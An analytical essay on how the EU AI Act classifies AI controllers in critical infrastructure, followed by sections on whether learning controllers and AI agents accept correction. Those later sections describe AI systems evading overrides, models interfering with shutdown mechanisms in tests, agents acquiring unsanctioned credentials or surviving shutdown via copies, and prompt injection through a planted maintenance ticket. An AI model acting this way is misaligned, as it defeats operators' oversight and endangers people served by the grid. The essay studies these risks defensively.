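- It is meant to serve as a safety component, which the Commission takes to mean something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
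- It helps manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The organisation using it is a "critical entity", which a member state has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a separate EU law on keeping essential services running.

The list of services is narrower than its wording suggests. Heating, for example, means district heating and cooling, in which one plant serves many buildings. If systems like those in the table used AI and their operators were designated, they would probably be treated as follows.

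| System | Position under point 2 |
|---|---|
| Adaptive traffic signals | Covered if the system adjusts the lights itself |
| Controller that disconnects feeders to protect the grid | Probably covered |
| Controller that fills a town's drinking-water tank | The service is listed, but the result depends on the controller's purpose and its backup |
| Heating controller inside an old people's home | Not covered, since it isn't district heating |
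| Train software | Not covered, though EU product rules may make it high-risk by another route |
| Safety system of a nuclear reactor | Excluded, because other treaties and laws govern nuclear safety |
| Storm surge barrier | Flood defence is not a listed service |

The requirement of designation is the Commission's own inference. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, and the Commission concludes that only entities designated under the directive are covered. A court could decide that the definition describes the infrastructure, regardless of who has been designated. The Commission's reading has the advantage that operators can tell whether the rules apply to them. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that it also leaves the same AI system outside the rules when an undesignated organisation uses it.

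Outsiders may not know whether an operator has been designated. The Commission explains that a designated entity needn't reveal its status even to its supplier, and can instead write the high-risk requirements into the contract. Many other operators may do the same for security or liability reasons, so outsiders can't infer designation from the contract. If even the company that builds the controller may not know, a resident has little chance of finding out whether the law covers her junction.

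An operator can't avoid a high-risk classification by involving a person in the system's decisions. The Commission says human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and that oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. The Commission also treats linked AI components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't avoid classification by splitting a controller into parts that look harmless on their own.

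The draft has no legal force, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), expects national authorities to follow the draft closely. The Commission was due to issue its guidance by 2 February 2026. SRD reports no formal timetable for a final version. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and has promised to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year.

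### Optimisation that can still endanger people

Many infrastructure controllers exist to save time, energy or money. The hardest question in the Commission's draft is whether these controllers are safety components. The EU changed the relevant law two months after the draft came out.

Under Article 3(14), something is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission applies both tests in its chapter on products, using the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Efficiency isn't a safety purpose, but the system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. A system that only adjusts heating schedules to a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would leave the home cold for an evening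 or raise the bill.

In the infrastructure chapter, which is stricter, the European Commission would count a system only if it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting danger, preventing harm or triggering a safe stop. Systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost would not count. Taken literally, this would give the town less protection than the household gas appliance. It would exclude a controller that fills the town's tank when electricity is cheap, even though a malfunction could leave a hospital without water.

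The Commission doesn't apply its own test consistently. Its draft classes as high-risk a traffic control system that gives some road users priority and improves the flow on busy roads, partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock, block ambulances and lead to crashes at busy junctions. Yet it excludes an AI that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid because the link to harm isn't direct, even though it accepts that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability. It also includes a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability but excludes one that detects anomalies for an operator to check, although an engineer in a control room might have trouble telling the two apart.

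The Omnibus then added three paragraphs to Article 6, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, and two of them bear on this question. Under paragraph 1a, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation are not safety components. This rule applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", with no carve-out for infrastructure. Under paragraph 1b, however, a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

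The better reading is therefore that the failure test now applies to infrastructure too, and that the pump scheduler could be high-risk. The opposing argument is that legislators wanted a narrower category. A recital of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that the old definition risked extending high-risk status too far, and leaves it to the provider to determine a system's purpose. But leaving this to the provider makes paragraph 1b more important, because without it a provider could escape the rules by calling its controller an efficiency tool in its marketing.

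Even the broader test wouldn't cover the problem on Mercer Street, because it concerns the consequences of a system failing, and SCOOT was doing what the city had set it to do. The European Commission's examples of failure include wrong outputs, loss of function, gradual drift and timing errors. None describes a controller that correctly optimises for an objective that gives no weight to pedestrians. In the products chapter, the Commission also excludes inconvenience without a safety hazard, which is how a city would probably describe a long wait at the kerb.

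Whether the controller is a safety component could depend on the junction's settings. If the AI can shorten the time people have to finish crossing, a malfunction could leave an elderly resident in front of moving cars, so the controller looks like a safety component. But if a fixed minimum outside the AI's control guarantees enough time, a malfunction may only lengthen the wait.

A good fallback can have the same effect. The European Commission wants anyone classifying an infrastructure system to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. At the tank, the monitor and the simple controller keep the water within safe limits whatever the complex controller does, so the complex controller might not be classified as high-risk. This rewards sound engineering and makes sense for outcome safety. But the law would then no longer require trained overseers, logs and a stop procedure, which serve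 accountability as well as safety.

This part of the draft counts only physical harm. The Commission excludes components designed solely to prevent "rights infringement". Software like Mushkani's gate, which pauses load shedding when one group loses a much larger share of its electricity than others, would not be a safety component if fairness were its only purpose.

### One signal controller in three versions

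Suppose the junction outside the old people's home is in an EU country, and the city installs its controller after the new duties start. In the first case, the city is a designated critical entity and the controller changes the lights itself. In the second, the same city buys a system that only analyses traffic and leaves the lights to its engineers. In the third, the controller changes the lights itself, but the city has not been designated.

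| | Changes the lights | Only advises | City not designated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the draft? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Must staff be able to stop it under Article 14? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the provider register it? | Yes, nationally | No | No |
| Can a pedestrian demand reasons under Article 86? | No | No | No |
| What could she complain about under Article 85? | A breach of the high-risk duties | Mainly a wrong classification | Mainly a wrong classification |

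The pedestrian is best protected when the controller changes the lights itself in a designated city. She can expect a trained person to be watching the signals and able to stop them, though she can't demand an explanation, an impact assessment or a pause. If a walk signal fails to appear all afternoon, she can phone the city, and someone with the power to intervene should be there to act on the call. She could also ask the national authority to check whether the city has met its duties. If she only thinks the waits are too long, the Act gives her no right she can enforce.

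The classification in that column comes from one of the Commission's examples, a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights. A manufacturer might still contest it by arguing that its AI only improves the flow of cars, while a separate device prevents conflicting green lights and a fixed setting protects the crossing time. That argument would rely on paragraph 1a and the draft's remark about backups, and it isn't obviously wrong.

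The advisory version is outside the high-risk rules because, in the Commission's example, a platform that provides insights without directly triggering changes doesn't protect anyone's physical safety. The classification is less clear if the software proposes a complete timing plan every five minutes and an engineer approves each one with a click, because the lights then follow the AI almost as closely as before. The Commission does not let human involvement change a system's classification, so there is a good case for treating this version like the first. The pedestrian would then gain a stop procedure but would still have no right to be given reasons.

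She has the fewest ways to contest the controller in the undesignated city. It may run the same code and cause the same waits as the designated city's controller, but the city has no duty under Article 14 to let anyone stop it. She can still use any remedy available under national law or through the city's complaints office, as Seattle's pedestrians used a meeting with officials. The data protection rights that Sarra discusses are unlikely to help in any of the three versions, because the controller makes no decision about her as an individual.

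### Old systems and new ones

The start date of 2 December 2027 applies fully only to new systems. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems in use before that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities that use these older systems must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

A city that switches on its signal controller in November 2027 therefore has until August 2030 to make it meet the requirements. A private electricity company that installs an AI controller in the same month may never have to do so, as long as it makes no major changes to the design. Infrastructure lasts for decades, so the company's controller could stay exempt for a long time.

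The rule may also discourage operators from correcting old systems, because a significant change brings the whole system under the Act, with all the costs of compliance. If residents persuade a private operator that its old controller has the wrong objective, the operator might prefer to adjust a few settings rather than redesign it. People will probably dispute what counts as a significant change, and an operator would want to know before agreeing to any change.

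### Is the infrastructure exemption justified?

Security is one reason to exempt infrastructure from the rules on openness. A public European list of the AI systems that protect substations and waterworks would help an attacker, as would an explanation of which circuits a utility never disconnects. The European Commission says that contracts for critical infrastructure often already limit disclosure of operational details.

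But the Act registers high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control, which are equally sensitive, in a secure, non-public section of the EU database that the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The legislators could have done the same for power grids. Security also doesn't explain why the Act requires no impact assessment for infrastructure systems, because under Article 27 a deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority. Officials there are bound by confidentiality, so they should be able to handle details such as a junction's location next to an old people's home.

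Giving reasons collectively would meet another possible defence of the exemption, that automated actions are too fast and too numerous to explain. A signal with a two-minute cycle completes 360 cycles in twelve hours. If 20 people wait in each, that is 7,200 waits a day at one junction, and no city could explain them all separately. A single published account of the signal's objective and settings would explain nearly all of them. Explanations also come after the event, so they wouldn't slow the lights down.

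The best argument for excluding infrastructure from Article 86 is that the article was written for decisions about individuals. A pedestrian, unlike a customer disputing a bill, has no file to correct, so deleting the exception would do little for her.

However, the exception applies to the whole of point 2, whatever kind of decision a system makes. A grid operator could use AI to prevent an overload by cutting off selected smart meters or turning down particular households' heat pumps. A household that loses its heating every cold evening while its neighbours don't has a specific complaint, and the security of the grid doesn't depend on hiding the reason from it. The Act gives the household no right to an explanation, although it may have to be told that an AI system is involved.

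The Act's criteria for adding high-risk uses to Annex III also count against such a broad exemption. The Commission has to consider whether people can opt out of the outcome, how much power the deployer has over them, and whether they can get redress under existing law. People can rarely opt out of their power grid or the junction outside their home. According to Recital 55, which the Commission cites, the Act includes infrastructure because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale. That reason supports the Act's strict safety rules, but it doesn't explain why the people in danger should be told less than a job applicant.

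A narrower exemption would keep sensitive details private but restore the impact assessment and entitle people to an explanation whenever a system singles them out. The operator could publish the system's objective and main settings for everyone else. The Commission can't make this change alone, because its power to amend Annex III doesn't extend to the exceptions in Articles 27, 49 and 86. But Article 49 requires infrastructure systems to be registered only "at national level", and it seems to leave each country free to publish part of its register. The pedestrian could learn that the controller exists and whom to ask about it from even a short public entry giving the operator, the system's purpose and an address for complaints.

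## Do learning controllers and AI agents accept correction?

The AI Act will require that staff can stop some of these controllers, but it can't determine how a controller behaves after staff hand control back. A controller with fixed rules carries on as before, but one that learns from experience may change its behaviour because of the override, and that change can make the next override less effective.

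### How an override becomes training data

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in total. Suppose the old people's home installs a heating controller that learns this way and is rewarded for saving energy. At eight every evening it lowers the heat in the lounge, where residents sit until ten. A member of staff who can work the control panel turns it back up, but she goes home at nine. The controller therefore gets very little reward for lowering the heat at eight. If it learns to wait until nine, it will avoid the override without having any representation of staff or overrides.

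In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagine a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn a higher reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. Roughly, they call a learning system safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted. Such a system does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

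### One step of Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning rules. Both store a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation, or state, s. It estimates the total reward that will follow if the controller takes that action and then carries on. After every action the controller moves the estimate towards a new target:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

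Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α sets how fast the controller learns, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Q-learning uses the highest value of any action b available in s′. Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action actually taken next, even if a person forced it.

In the lounge (with invented numbers), lowering the heat at eight has a value of 8 so far, and waiting until nine has a value of 7. Lowering it brings an immediate reward of 1. In the next state, keeping the heat low is worth 10 and turning it up is worth 2. Staff turn it up. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the two rules give:

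| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Next action used in the update | Low heat, the best available | High heat, which staff chose |
| Target | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |
| New value of lowering the heat at eight | 8 + 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 9 | 8 + 0.5 × (2.8 − 8) = 5.4 |
| Value of waiting until nine | 7 | 7 |
| Preferred time the next evening | Eight | Nine |

One override is enough to change Sarsa's preference here because α is large. With a smaller α, the result depends on how often staff override the controller. If they do so on a fraction p of evenings and the other values stay the same, Sarsa's estimate for eight o'clock settles around 10 − 7.2p. This falls below 7 once p exceeds about 0.42, so with overrides three evenings a week, the controller would eventually learn to wait until nine.

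Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa isn't, but it becomes so with a small change to its update, which must use an action the controller would have chosen itself instead of the one staff forced on it.

A controller that ignores overrides also doesn't learn from them. The Q-learning version could lower the heat at eight every evening for years, however often staff turn it up, until somebody adds the residents' comfort to the reward. Sarsa might have done better, but only by chance, because neither rule distinguishes between satisfying the staff and evading them. If waiting until ten had been one of its options, Sarsa could have avoided the override by leaving the heat on until the lounge was empty, which is what staff wanted.

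### Where the proof stops applying

The proof for Q-learning assumes that the controller faces a finite number of states that it can tell apart, and that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The controller must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Interruptions can become more likely over time, but only slowly enough that the controller keeps exploring. The guarantee applies only to long-run behaviour, so it doesn't cover the controller's first winter.

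A real building fails several of these conditions. The controller may not detect that a window is open, and the building changes when somebody insulates the roof. No responsible designer would let the controller turn the heating off in January to see what happens. If staff override it every evening, it gets no data on what happens when the low heat continues. Large systems also tend to estimate values with a neural network instead of storing each one separately. An update for one state can then change the values of others, so the proof for separately stored values no longer applies.

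Controllers that plan from predictions may have a similar problem. A network trained to predict energy use from past data could associate high energy use with whatever the controller did just before staff took over, if the data include those hours. Engineers can reduce this risk by marking every forced action in the log and leaving those periods out of the training data. To check for evasion in the lounge, they could count how often the controller lowers the heat in the hour after the panel's only trained user goes home, and see whether the number rises over the months. Whatever the controller learns, a separate backup like those used in runtime assurance can still take over, as long as the controller can't alter it.

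### Corrigibility

AI researchers use a broader term, corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite any incentive to resist. Any system with a goal has such an incentive, because it is less likely to achieve that goal if someone switches it off or reprograms it. A heating controller can do little to resist, but an AI agent, meaning an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools and permissions people have given it, may be able to edit the script that would shut it down.

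In tests since 2025, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, while others complied. Telling a model explicitly to allow the shutdown generally helped but didn't always work, and researchers disagree about whether the cause was anything like self-preservation or just conflicting instructions. The tests were artificial and don't show how an agent would behave in a control room. Still, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) write in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about. A utility would be unwise to rely solely on an agent's cooperation to stop it.

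Even a system that accepted every correction from its operator would mainly serve the people in charge. If the operator told a load-shedding controller to keep an unfair setting, the controller would keep it, so a household that kept losing power would need some way to correct the operator.

### What grids use in 2026

Most AI in service on power grids is narrower than an agent. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that grid operators use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand. In recent years, AI has also started to adjust heating and cooling in large buildings and to move electricity use to cheaper times of day. When RAND modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, adjusting heating and cooling more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Moving electricity use improved reserves but had little effect on prices.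 RAND also warned that an AI might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's overall performance. The people living in those homes would want to contest that kind of objective.

AI agents are at an earlier stage. Researchers at Argonne, an American national laboratory, built GridMind, a group of specialised agents that analyse the grid and explain the results in ordinary language. One of the researchers calls it "a reasoning partner for grid operators" in a promotional article, *Argonne's GridMind powering the control room of the future with AI agents*. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes three deployments moving from pilot to production, but OATI is a software supplier with an interest in presenting them as ready. In cyber defence, agentic systems are only "beginning to emerge", according to *Governing Machine-speed Cyber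 Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026). There is little public evidence that any grid lets an AI agent switch equipment without a person's approval.

A successful pilot may also bring no lasting benefit. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide for utilities, cites data from many industries suggesting that only 5 per cent of AI pilot projects deliver lasting value. It attributes most failures to a poor match between a business's needs and its capabilities, and fewer to the technology.

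The official count may also be too low because some AI use is undocumented. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or documentation, for instance to troubleshoot equipment or write code. If an engineer pastes a chatbot's switching plan into the control system, the chatbot gains some influence over the grid, and nobody can remove that influence by revoking its permission, because none was granted.

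The industry is still developing its tests. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, leads *SAFERai*, an initiative that is building a risk framework and assessment tools "needed before AI is deployed into utility workflows". More than 25 organisations, including PG&E, have joined as founding members, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem has issued a second edition of its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026). The guidance cites an independent review that found a need for clear accountability and effective oversight as electricity networks deploy more AI.

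### What correction requires of an agent's permissions

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to relieve an overloaded power line by switching some streets to another line. The agent reads sensor data, makes a plan and sends commands to switches. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the utility should decide whether the agent has authority at every tool call (a request that makes an outside system do something), not just once when the task begins. They also say a person should be able to delegate a bounded task, see how the agent used its authority, intervene while it works and contest the result afterwards.

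#### Limited authority

Surapani and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the human user through the organisation, the main agent and any sub-agents to the equipment. Authority should shrink, or at least not grow, at each link. If an engineer may operate all the feeders in her district, the agent might get access to only the five it needs, and a sub-agent that only reads sensors would get no authority to switch anything. Without such limits, an agent holding the utility's general password could carry out an instruction from someone who had no right to give it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

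An agent that may disconnect a feeder for up to 15 minutes per call can do so 32 times in a row, leaving the street without power for eight hours even though each call stays within its limit. The utility therefore needs to limit the running total as well as each call. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such totals one of the field's two main unsolved problems, along with enforcing permissions while an agent runs.

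#### An enforcement point

An enforcement point is software that allows or refuses each tool call, much like the gate in the Right-to-Override proposal. Because it runs outside the model, it can stop an agent that ignores instructions, as long as the agent has no other way to operate the switches and can't change the enforcement point's rules.

The enforcement point also has to consider where the idea for an action came from. An attacker may have written an instruction to open a certain switch into a maintenance ticket that the agent reads. If the engineer is allowed to open that switch, a check of her authority alone would let the call through. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the enforcement point to use both the chain of delegated authority and the origin of the information behind the request as evidence. An outside document could then inform the agent's plan without gaining the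 engineer's authority.

Asking a person to approve each action doesn't fully solve this. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid assistant that only gives advice, using manuals, past incidents and notes about the network. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The scenario is hypothetical, but the operator's mistake closely resembles the automation bias found in radiologists.

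#### Revocation during a task

Many systems give a program a credential that stays valid for a fixed period. Suppose the agent's credential lasts an hour, the switches check only whether it has expired, and the engineer withdraws permission after ten minutes. At one call every five seconds, the agent could still make 600 calls. If the enforcement point checks a current list of permissions on every call, it can refuse the agent's next one. The utility also has to revoke any credentials that sub-agents hold.

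Stopping an agent immediately can cause harm, as at the water tank. To move a street's supply from one power line to another, the agent might open the first switch and then close the second. If the engineer revokes its permission between the two steps, the street is left without power. Revocation therefore needs a tested fallback that finishes or undoes the operation without the agent. Thapa and colleagues include rollback paths in what they call bounded deployment, along with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems and human approval for certain actions.

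#### A record for later challenges

Surapani and colleagues represent each call by seven pieces of information, which would also make a useful log entry:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain of authority | Engineer on duty, utility, main agent, switching agent |
| Operation | Disconnect |
| Target | Feeder 12 |
| Details of the request | 15 minutes |
| Delegated scope | Feeders 10 to 14, for this overload only |
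| Time and session | 18:04, eleventh call of the task |
| Origin of the information | Line sensors and one maintenance ticket |

With such an entry, an investigator could tell whether the engineer asked for the disconnection, the agent exceeded its limits, or a false ticket misled it. Different people would be responsible in each case, and the remedies would differ. A log that contains only "feeder 12 opened by automation" would not let the investigator tell these cases apart.

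The household on feeder 12 may have no standing to contest the agent's action under this scheme, even if the record is perfect. Surapani and colleagues want actions to be contestable by the person whose request, data, consent or role starts or limits the work. The engineer fits that description well, but the household didn't delegate anything, and the agent may not have used any data about it. A utility could fix this by letting customers request the entries for their own feeder, in a form that doesn't expose the network to attack, and by naming someone with the power to change the agent's scope.

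The paper reviews 89 sources and argues for the design, but it doesn't measure how well the design works on a power grid. It finds that few documented deployments reliably trace each action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and leave it open to challenge.

### When many operators use AI

A grid can perform badly even if each operator can stop its own AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, simulates a grid as a game. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much of their customers' demand to serve. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, but all lose if production and demand don't match.

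On each turn the model picks one operator at random and lets it change its choice, unless a communication fault has cut it off. The chance of picking an action grows with its payoff:

Pr(action) ∝ exp(T × payoff)

A higher T makes the best action more likely, but worse ones remain possible. If T is 1 and an action is 5 points worse than the best, an operator picks it about 1/148 as often as the best one. Over 1,000 turns, that could happen several times.

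Tapia and colleagues changed one capability at a time and gave it to between one and twelve operators of each type. They ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 turns.

| What AI adds | How the model represents it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | AI operators consider every action, others only those close to their current one | With many AI operators, more runs slide into a poor outcome |
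| Speed | AI operators get more turns | Settles at a stable level |
| Reliable communication | AI operators are half as likely to be cut off | Settles at a stable level |
| Better selection | AI operators have a higher T | Settles at a stable level |

With only one AI operator of each type, wider choice raised total welfare slowly and steadily. With a few more, welfare rose faster and stayed fairly stable. With still more, it rose even faster, but more and more runs then dropped to a much worse level and seldom recovered. An unrestricted operator can make a very large mistake, which the next operator may be unable to offset because it runs a different type of business or has limits of its own. Operators restricted to small steps acted as a buffer. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI operators to small steps too, the runs became stable but ended at a lower level of welfare than with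 one or a few unrestricted AI operators.

The result is weaker evidence about AI than it may appear, because none of the simulated operators used an AI system. "AI" in this test meant the ability to consider every action, which every operator had in the older model that Tapia and colleagues adapted. When they reran that model, which doesn't distinguish between AI and people, many runs also ended in the poor outcome. The danger therefore comes from combining large steps with occasional bad choices, and a reckless human with the same freedom would cause it too. The model also doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures, and it measures only total welfare, so it can't show who bears the loss.

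RAND's account for general readers adds an explanation that the working paper doesn't support. It describes operators without AI as struggling to make sense of unexpected moves by operators with AI. In the working paper, the operators without AI help to keep the grid stable.

Limiting how much an agent may change in one step is still a sensible precaution because it keeps mistakes small enough for others to correct. An enforcement point could apply the limit. Tapia and colleagues recommend either human oversight or keeping AI out of critical positions. They also suggest that a central authority might move the grid out of the poor outcome by having several operators change course together. ERCOT could do this in Texas in February 2021 because the utilities had to follow its order at once. A manager who switches off her own company's AI cannot make the other companies change course.

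### A framework of 111 controls

The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector, which Suhail Ahmad Rana published as a preprint in April 2026, is one attempt to turn these requirements into rules for electric utilities. According to Rana's *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure*, the framework has 111 controls (specific safeguards that an organisation can check) in 11 risk areas, which apply at seven points in a system's life.

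The framework supplements NERC CIP, the mandatory cybersecurity standards for North America's main power grid. Rana argues that no mandatory standard covers four problems that AI creates for the grid: tampering with a model, attacks designed to mislead it, the gradual decline of its accuracy, and its influence on operators. A conventional security audit would not cover the last problem, because an attacker who manipulates an assistant into recommending the wrong switch doesn't need to break into the switch itself.

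Linking the controls to existing standards should make them easier to adopt, since utilities already employ people to show that they comply with NERC CIP. But the framework is voluntary, and Rana also offers advisory services based on his research. Having 111 controls doesn't show that they work, since a utility could complete them all and still not know how long it takes to revoke an agent's permissions unless it tries. It is also designed for the bulk grid, so the controller that a local utility uses to choose which streets lose power may be outside the framework's scope.

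### When legal authority isn't enough

If an agent escapes all these controls, a government might try to cut the electricity to the computers it runs on. Colgan and colleagues treat this as the last of six steps in the United States. The earlier ones include revoking the agent's credentials, shutting down the model and asking the data centre's operator to switch off the building. They conclude that American officials currently couldn't cut the power both quickly and legally.

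Giving officials that authority would not be enough. Data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost grid power. A utility could therefore obey a lawful order to disconnect a data centre within minutes, and the agent could keep working. Officials would also have to know which building to disconnect, and the agent might have copies elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. San Diego had the same problem on a much smaller scale when it ordered its streetlight cameras off and found that they had no separate switch.
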